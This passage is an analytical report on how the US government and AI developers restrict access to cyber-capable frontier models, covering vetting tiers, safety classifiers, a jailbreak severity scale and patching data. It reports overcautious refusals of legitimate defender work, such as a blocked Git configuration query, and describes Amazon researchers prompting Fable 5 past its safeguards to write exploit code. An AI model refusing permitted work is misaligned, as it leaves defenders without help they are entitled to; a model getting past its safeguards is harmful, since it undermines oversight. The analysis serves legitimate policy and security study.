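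OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the plan on 24 June. The same day, he discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. In a memo the next day, reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

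The preview began on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. Around 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI described the process more mildly in public than Altman did in his memo to employees. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the first users are trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Taken literally, that could mean OpenAI chose its customers and sent officials the names, whereas Altman described a process in which officials could refuse a customer. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman was telling employees how the launch would work, and Axios also reported that the government had approved the participants. Whether officials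 turned anyone down isn't known. If they accepted every name, the approval process affected how many early users there were much more than who they were.

The limits applied to all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The government's concern about Sol is easy to understand. OpenAI reported that Sol rivalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, while producing about a third as much text. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach "critical", the level in its own safety rules that requires the strictest precautions.

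The case for holding back Terra is weaker. OpenAI said it performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price. Officials may have wanted to test the whole family before deciding, since all three versions improved at cybersecurity tasks when they had more time to reason. Still, the restriction kept a cheaper alternative to GPT-5.5 off the market.

During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the company had its go-ahead by Tuesday 7 July. OpenAI announced the public launch late that night and made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the approved companies got it.

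Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth", and he called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't say what the changes were. If they fixed real weaknesses in the safeguards, the review improved security regardless of which companies were on the list, and officials might have achieved the same improvement by testing the model before any customer had it.

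OpenAI cooperated but made its reservations public. It called the preview a short-term step towards broader availability and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", partly because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

A White House official denied that the government had given any go-ahead. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. This was legally correct for GPT-5.6, because no order bound OpenAI and it could have launched on 26 June without breaking any rule that officials had cited. It was not true for Anthropic, whose licence requirement was as mandatory as any other export control. OpenAI decided how to answer the government's request less than two weeks after seeing its main competitor lose two products in one evening.

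### CNBC's report that the government now chooses

Both models were on general sale by mid-July, but CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, published on 17 July, reported that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the latest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the members of their own cybersecurity programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. One of the two people said that partners would need the government's explicit approval in future.

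The mechanism was to be Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week to find and fix software flaws with private companies. According to one person, it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get new models. This would go well beyond the June order, whose clearinghouse was for software vulnerabilities.

The White House official told CNBC that testing and meetings are voluntary and that the companies decide when and how widely to release their models, nearly the same answer Axios had received ten days earlier. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* concluded that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority" over the strongest models, and called the shift structural. But that article relies on CNBC's reporting and has no sources of its own, so it adds no evidence for this claim.

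Lutnick's letter of 26 June and Altman's memo both show the government approving particular customers. The evidence that Gold Eagle was meant to have a permanent role is weaker. It comes from one anonymous person in the week the programme started, when plans could easily have changed.

Kessler's on-the-record testimony is closer to CNBC's account than the denial is. A congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the process was voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path laid out in the June order. A developer can therefore decline to take part, but it risks getting a letter like the one Anthropic received, and that risk may mean officials seldom need to send another.

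### Later releases

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first major test of CNBC's prediction. The government reviewed the model before its release. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, stressing that it was voluntary and adding, "But we of course did it."

Much of the caution around Astra came from OpenAI itself. The company had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capability, and Astra became the first model it placed at that level. The first users were organisations in OpenAI's own Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

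Altman confirmed a review of the model, but not approval of each customer. Officials may have done both. The government said in October that trusted partners came from customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, so it was still involved in selection. It didn't say whether officials removed names, added any, or accepted the lists unchanged. Astra reached the public within days, although OpenAI rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which took 13 days. So officials either had fewer objections this time or had resolved them before the launch.

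The government's role in the autumn releases is less clear. Neither the developers nor the White House appears to have said whether officials chose the first users of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October or Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in November. By then Anthropic had opened its three access tiers, and security teams applied to the company to join them. It looks as if the developer was again choosing its own users, a practice CNBC's sources had expected to end, but officials could also have been checking the names in private, as they did in June.

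## What an approved company gets that others do not

The organisations that officials approved in June got Mythos 5, which answers requests that Fable 5 blocks. The public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. The two are the same model, so Mythos 5 is no cleverer, and Anthropic launched them at the same price.

For most work, approval makes little difference. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a block, and in those sessions it performed about as well as the version for approved companies. The November versions also seem close. On a benchmark of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The difference is larger for security work. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests with the safeguards on, although nobody in those tests was trying to get around the safeguards.

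OpenAI also offers its models at several levels of permissiveness, but it trains a separate version for the top level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models respond to requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. The public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them. The version of Sol supplied to vetted defenders, which lacks the outer filters, responded to 2.0%, and the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0%. Removing the filters barely raised the rate because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse.

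These percentages measure willingness rather than skill, and tests of skill gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but Sol did best in a harder test when runs were the standard length. So at both OpenAI and Anthropic, approval gives a company permission more than extra ability.

### How the safety classifier works

Fable 5's classifiers look for three kinds of request: those about cybersecurity, those about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic sorts the cybersecurity requests into four categories:

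- **Prohibited:** ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and hiding an attack from security software. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use:** writing exploits, breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test it, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. The classifiers should block these too.
- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning publicly accessible systems, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Many of these requests get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction.
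- **Benign:** debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches and analysing logs. Any block here is probably a mistake.

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks Fable 5 to fix a flaw that her colleagues have already found. The classifier should label the request benign, and Fable 5 answers it. She then asks for an exploit to test the fix. The classifier flags this request as high-risk, so the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells her about the switch. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, so it may help her or refuse. The classifiers also check what Fable 5 writes, so they can still block a request that looks harmless.

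Her second request was legitimate, but a criminal could have typed the same words. Anthropic therefore plans to block such work in Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows.

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and it calls this a safety margin. To see why, imagine a classifier that scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and suppose that nearly all the harmful ones score above 60. If Anthropic blocked everything above 60, it would miss the few harmful requests that score 55. If it blocks everything above 40, it catches those, along with many harmless requests that score between 40 and 60. The lower threshold also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak. A trick that takes ten points off a request's score lets a request at 45 through, but not one at 90. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Anthropic's.)

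The company set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a poor measure of how often they interrupt security teams, because most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking an earlier Anthropic model in April for help finding interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. He got a message that his request appeared to violate the usage policy.

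Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and keeps a record of all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding weaknesses. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing.

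Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards seems to have grown quickly. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards robust enough. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch, so the work may have been nearly finished by 2 June, but the company didn't explain the change in its launch announcement.

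### How Anthropic and OpenAI check their users

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself. For most of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The new members were based in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. There was no public application form, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

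The Cyber Verification Program does have a form. It began in April with reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful models, and since October it has covered Mythos as well. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, set out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | People covered | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
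| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and attests that it has certain protections. For Defense Access these are fairly light, such as a second proof of identity at login. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and evidence of competence. For example, a security firm can show public credit for discovering a flaw, and a company's in-house team can show professional certificates or a redacted test report. Most of these requirements concern whether the applicant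 is who it says it is and can keep its access safe. Anthropic seems to rely largely on attestations to judge whether access will be kept safe.

Anthropic requires data retention for approved users so that it can monitor for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. By default, its staff can review conversations that its automated systems flag. It forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every tier. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and it can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

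OpenAI began with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for test attacks and similar work. Vetted defenders on the middle level still could not get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two levels, Daybreak Blue for general defence and Daybreak Red for offensive testing.

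Customers in both tiers must pass identity checks, accept monitoring and sign a commitment about how they will use the model. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that is hard to steal remotely. OpenAI limits use to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, and it forbids resale. Customers with Daybreak Red access need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model.

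Blue, the lower Daybreak tier, has become less useful for work with the newest models. In August, it removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model. By late November, only Red members got fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital's security team with Blue access can still use Astra, but under the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for defenders of essential services. That should help such a team with the cost, though the team would presumably still need approval.

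A company can benefit from Mythos without approval to use it directly. Since 21 August, business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but they can't give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. If that's right, many firms that mainly want to repair their own software may not need a place on any list. A firm still needs approval if it wants to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw.

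### How company checks differ from a government list

Teams applying for Red Team Access can read in advance what evidence to send, and a team that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. The annex to Lutnick's June letter had no published requirements for organisations that wanted to join, and no known way to apply. Red Team Access also covers only the people on a named team, whereas the June letter reportedly exempted whole organisations and their foreign employees.

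A company that fails Anthropic's checks also loses less access than one left off the annex. It can still use the public models and any lower tier it qualifies for. On 26 June, a company missing from the annex could not use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which was still off the market.

The developers still have considerable discretion. An applicant that matches one of Anthropic's published descriptions isn't guaranteed approval, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which is hard for an outsider to measure. Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it sells a tool that scans code for flaws and decides which security firms, some of them with similar products, may use its best model.

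The two kinds of approval differ least for Specialized Access, the least restricted tier. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government", so officials still have an acknowledged role in choosing who gets it. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists some grounds for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and the risk of misuse when an organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Intelligence agencies may know more than Anthropic about the first risk. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models, so some organisations have this access because Anthropic invited them earlier.

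### What Amazon found in Fable 5

All these checks apply to people who ask for more access, but the dispute that took both models off the market in June was about what someone could get from the public version.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of 11 June to share its report. Axios' sources said the researchers had reached capabilities that posed a national security threat. However, Ma (2026) reported on 13 June that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings said the research wasn't geared toward offensive purposes.

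Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the method had only given users access to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a safety margin.

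Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back. The tests are still fairly specific, since Anthropic named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them. They are good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have produced. Anthropic had described the flaws it saw demonstrated as minor and already known, and a test on simple, known flaws can't show how Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same method on code with difficult, undiscovered ones.

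Anthropic says the classifier it trained in response blocks the method in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the new classifier can't have hindered attackers much. Blocked requests even go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws, although its own safeguards may stop it from answering. The classifier probably did more to settle the dispute with the government than to make software safer.

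The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald also reported that CAISI had independently tested and approved the new ones. A favourable view from CAISI's researchers would carry some weight, because their own department had imposed the controls. But the account of their view comes from Anthropic, and it concerns the general strength of the safeguards, which doesn't settle whether Amazon's method was dangerous.

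### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government could disagree so sharply partly because they had no shared way to rate a jailbreak. Security specialists already have a standard scale for software flaws. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, drafted one for jailbreaks, which scores each on four measures:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
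- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique in the first place.

The sum of the scores puts the jailbreak at one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the sum is too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak starts at level 0, however easy or well known it is.

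Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic says its tests showed no capability gain from Amazon's finding, so the finding would start at level 0. The government took two models off the market because of the finding. A shared scale might have prevented that, but only if officials had accepted Anthropic's comparison tests or run their own. The draft does not require a government to wait for a score before acting.

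Rating jailbreaks against existing tools also has a drawback, because each strong new model raises the baseline for the next one. If every jailbreak gives attackers only slightly more help than they could get elsewhere, each will rate low even as the total help available to them grows. This hardly matters for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it matters more to a government deciding whether the public should have such models at all.

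### Why the list depends on the public safeguards

When Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview in April, there was no public version to jailbreak, so an outsider who wanted the model's abilities had to get them through an approved organisation or steal them from Anthropic. Fable 5, which has since gone on sale, uses the same underlying model. Someone who could reliably defeat its safeguards would have roughly what an approved company has, and even perfect vetting of the companies on the list would not prevent this.

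OpenAI's arrangement gives more protection because a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't turn it into GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the gain is probably small because the two models are close in skill.

How much protection a list gives depends on how hard the public version of the model is to jailbreak. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June, but it thinks preventing them completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that its monitoring catches the attacker first. This approach should work better against a criminal who needs weeks of access than against someone who needs only one good exploit.

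Anthropic and OpenAI can protect the upper tiers by making the public safeguards stricter, but stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from repairing weaknesses. Defenders who run into such limits have a reason to apply for a higher tier, and by December Anthropic was warning applicants that high demand had pushed Red Team reviews past the two-week target.

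## Whether approved defenders gain a useful head start

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it and write an exploit. Defenders have to find the same flaw, confirm that it is real, write a patch and install it on every machine that runs the software. If both sides receive a powerful flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers can strike while defenders are still working through those steps. An approved list is meant to let defenders start first.

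Researchers had worked out much of this reasoning before Mythos existed. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed a middle way between publishing a model in full and keeping it secret, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer could then limit what users did, and users could not remove the limits by altering a copy of the model.

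Structured access makes it possible to treat users differently, but it doesn't by itself favour defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", which aims to favour them. A developer would promote wide use of low-risk cyber abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Some defenders would still get access to the most dangerous abilities, so that they could prepare for adversaries getting them too. In May, Anthropic similarly described Project Glasswing as a way to give the most important defenders "an asymmetric advantage".

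Approved defenders get a head start only if attackers can't get an equally good tool elsewhere in the meantime. How much defenders gain then depends on how quickly they install fixes and how many people those fixes protect.

### A worked example

A small calculation helps to show how much each of these things matters. All the numbers in it are assumptions. Let L be the lead time in days, τ (the Greek letter tau) the typical repair time, and s the share of exposed systems that the early repairs cover. The share of flaws that defenders fix before attackers get the tool is then

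s × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

where e is about 2.718. The part in brackets assumes that defenders fix the same proportion of the remaining flaws every day. If τ is 60 days, they have fixed half the flaws on covered systems after about 42 days and 63% after 60, while a few flaws linger for a very long time.

| Share of systems covered (s) | Lead time (L) | Repair time (τ) | Share of flaws fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
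| 0.6 | 90 days | 60 days | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 60 days | 60 days | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 44 days | 60 days | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 90 days | 30 days | 0.57 |

Suppose a government starts with a narrow list that covers 60% of systems and keeps attackers out for 90 days. Defenders fix 47% of the flaws in time. A wider list might leak sooner, because each extra organisation has staff who could lose a password or sell their access. But if it covers 90% of systems and keeps attackers out for 60 days, defenders fix 57%. On these numbers, widening the list is worthwhile unless it cuts the lead by about half, to 44 days or less.

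A longer lead can't make up for poor coverage either. With s at 0.6, defenders never fix more than 60% of the flaws, while those on the wider list pass that level after 66 days. Faster repair helps as much as wider coverage in this example, because defenders on the narrow list also reach 57% if they halve their repair time to 30 days.

But the ranking depends on what one counts. Attackers often need only one flaw, so the share of systems that are completely repaired may matter more. If each system has two flaws and defenders fix them independently, the two lists tie, with about 36% of systems free of both flaws. With three flaws per system, the narrow list does better, 28% to 23%, because the wide list's shorter lead lowers the chance of fixing each flaw. The calculation shows that a government can't judge a list by its lead time alone, but it doesn't prove that wide lists are better.

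s measures the share of exposed systems covered, not the number of organisations on the list. When a large software maker fixes a flaw, the patch goes to all its customers, whether or not they are on the list. A handful of companies that make browsers and operating systems could therefore cover most of the country's exposed systems, while a hundred banks repairing their own programs might cover only a small share. A hospital that uses one of those browsers can benefit without access to Mythos by installing the update. However, these patches don't help with software that an organisation wrote for itself, or with a system that its own staff set up badly.

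Even a well-chosen list achieves little if the lead is very short. The approved companies had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before the public did. With a repair time of 60 days, defenders covering 90% of systems would fix about 18% of flaws in those 13 days. The benefit may have been larger, since the public version came with safeguards that would have slowed attackers.

### What early access has produced so far

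Finding flaws has been the quick part of the work. According to Anthropic, roughly 50 partners found Glasswing's first 10,000 serious flaws, and most had each found hundreds by 22 May. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than human testers'.

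Firefox is the best published example of a head start that led to repairs. When Mozilla tried Mythos Preview on version 150 of the browser, it discovered 271 flaws and repaired them. Its earlier search of version 148, using Claude Opus 4.6, had turned up less than a tenth of that number. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be entirely due to the model. But the fixes went into a released product, and they should have reached most users quickly because Firefox normally updates itself.

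Anthropic doesn't give a total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have patches, so the other evidence is indirect. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, released more than five times its usual number of patches at once, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). All three companies write their own software and employ people to fix it. Nobody has published how many of these fixes came from restricted models rather than from public ones or ordinary testing.

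The record for open-source software is much more detailed and much less encouraging. Anyone can read and change open-source programs for free, and volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic scans these programs itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A message on the mailing list of Openwall, a security project, preserves the May figures for reports and patches (Openwall, 2026).

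| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number waiting for a patch tripled, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

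Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or possible vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone sorted through the results. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% as real. They agreed less often with the model about how serious the flaws were. As of May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and put only 62% of them in those two categories, well below the 89% agreement in Anthropic's first sample of 198 reports.

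Reports also wait in a queue before they reach anyone who could write a patch. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to a lack of capacity. It sent maintainers a further 3,225 findings without the independent check, sometimes at their request, and some of these may be false alarms.

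In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that developers conventionally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released quietly, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked the company to slow down. The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, because by 2 November maintainers had known about all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, they would cover fewer than 40% of them.

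Under the calculation above, that implies a repair time of roughly 330 days or more, so a 90-day lead with 60% coverage would protect about 14% of systems' flaws instead of 47%. This estimate is rough because it ignores quiet patches, false alarms and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, unless that average covers only the bugs that maintainers had finished with. In May, maintainers had finished with 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported.

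Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" in the data, objected to the company's refusal to release details, and said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. The Firefox comparison is evidence against his claim about Mythos. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, although publishing the details of a flaw before a patch exists would help attackers.

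Anthropic's partial answer is a ledger of 7,349 entries, each containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of a finding. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. In June, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 27 fixed flaws in the public ledger, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 security advisories. The ledger also lacked a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had described in its April announcement, though the dashboard listed it by November. The remaining mismatch may partly reflect Anthropic's rule of naming a flaw only after its disclosure period ends.

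Anthropic's May update reported that in the three weeks after the company launched Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that was on general sale and weaker than Mythos. The open-source programme, which had the stronger model, had 97 patches at the time and still only 629 in November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own code while open-source projects relied mostly on volunteers. The flaws the companies patched may also have been easier to fix. But the comparison suggests that having staff to write patches matters more than having early access to the restricted model.

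If defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair, an approved list adds little by giving them a better tool for finding flaws. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed in June that open-source projects and the companies supporting them were already shifting away from finding more flaws. A list would still help by keeping the tool from attackers, because each day of delay gives defenders another day to make repairs. But each day protects fewer flaws when repair is slow. With 60% coverage, the first day of lead protects about 1% of flaws if the repair time is 60 days, and less than 0.2% if it is 330.

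### Gold Eagle and the queue of reports

When many organisations search the same software with similar models, they find many of the same flaws. A volunteer who maintains the software may then get the same bug report from five companies, along with several reports of bugs that don't exist. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which opened in July, could reduce this waste. Under the June order, as published in the Federal Register, its job is to coordinate who scans what, check the results, and help decide which patches come first.

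Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads and CISA helps to run. Vulnerability reports arrive through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software analyses and ranks the reports, and the institute's CERT Coordination Center may then contact the developers concerned.

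Gold Eagle could in principle raise s without giving anyone a restricted model, because it can pass a fix to everyone affected, no matter who found the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote an international standard on handling vulnerabilities, thinks AI has upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. She told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that checked reports and removed duplicates before they reached maintainers would be valuable if officials ran it well.

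Other specialists saw less need for the checking. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, said organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from imaginary ones, and the 94% confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard fits that. He thought the government would be more useful telling people about flaws and what they could do about them. Officials know things a software company doesn't, such as which industries a criminal gang has started to target, so they could help developers choose which flaws to fix first. They could also advise factories and waterworks on other ways to protect unusual equipment that can't be patched.

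Gold Eagle has to overcome several practical problems before it can do this:

- Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center lacked the money for enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or even months.
- Most people who find a flaw will still tell the software's developer first. Scanning by researchers outside the scheme will continue as before.
- The Treasury has little experience of coordinating vulnerabilities. Alex Stamos, the security chief at an AI coding security firm, pointed out that Congress had given a similar job to CISA, and argued for restoring that agency's staff instead.
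- A single database of unpatched flaws is a valuable target. Moussouris called it a "bug jackpot" for hackers who would otherwise have to break into many separate projects.

Some critics have interests of their own. Chainguard, for example, runs Athena, one of several industry projects that coordinate work on vulnerabilities. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, and the Linux Foundation has Akrites. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, describes federal, state and private schemes emerging at the same time. A company with one flaw to report may now have to decide which schemes to tell, and in what order.

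Participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary, and companies may hesitate to share information. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether industry trusts it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. If a bank tells the Treasury about a weakness in its payment system and criminals exploit that weakness before the bank fixes it, the report could be used in court as evidence that the bank knew about it.

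At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving vulnerability information and prioritising patches, CyberScoop reported. In August, Moussouris urged officials to establish a baseline for judging later whether the clearinghouse had helped. There appears to be no public count of the flaws fixed through it, so for now the case for Gold Eagle is based on its design.

### The limits of faster patching

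If repair is the slow step, the remedy is to repair faster. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers were therefore often ahead before Anthropic announced Mythos. The government has since tightened its own deadlines. A CISA directive of 10 June gives civilian federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an automated security briefing and so a weak source for the details.

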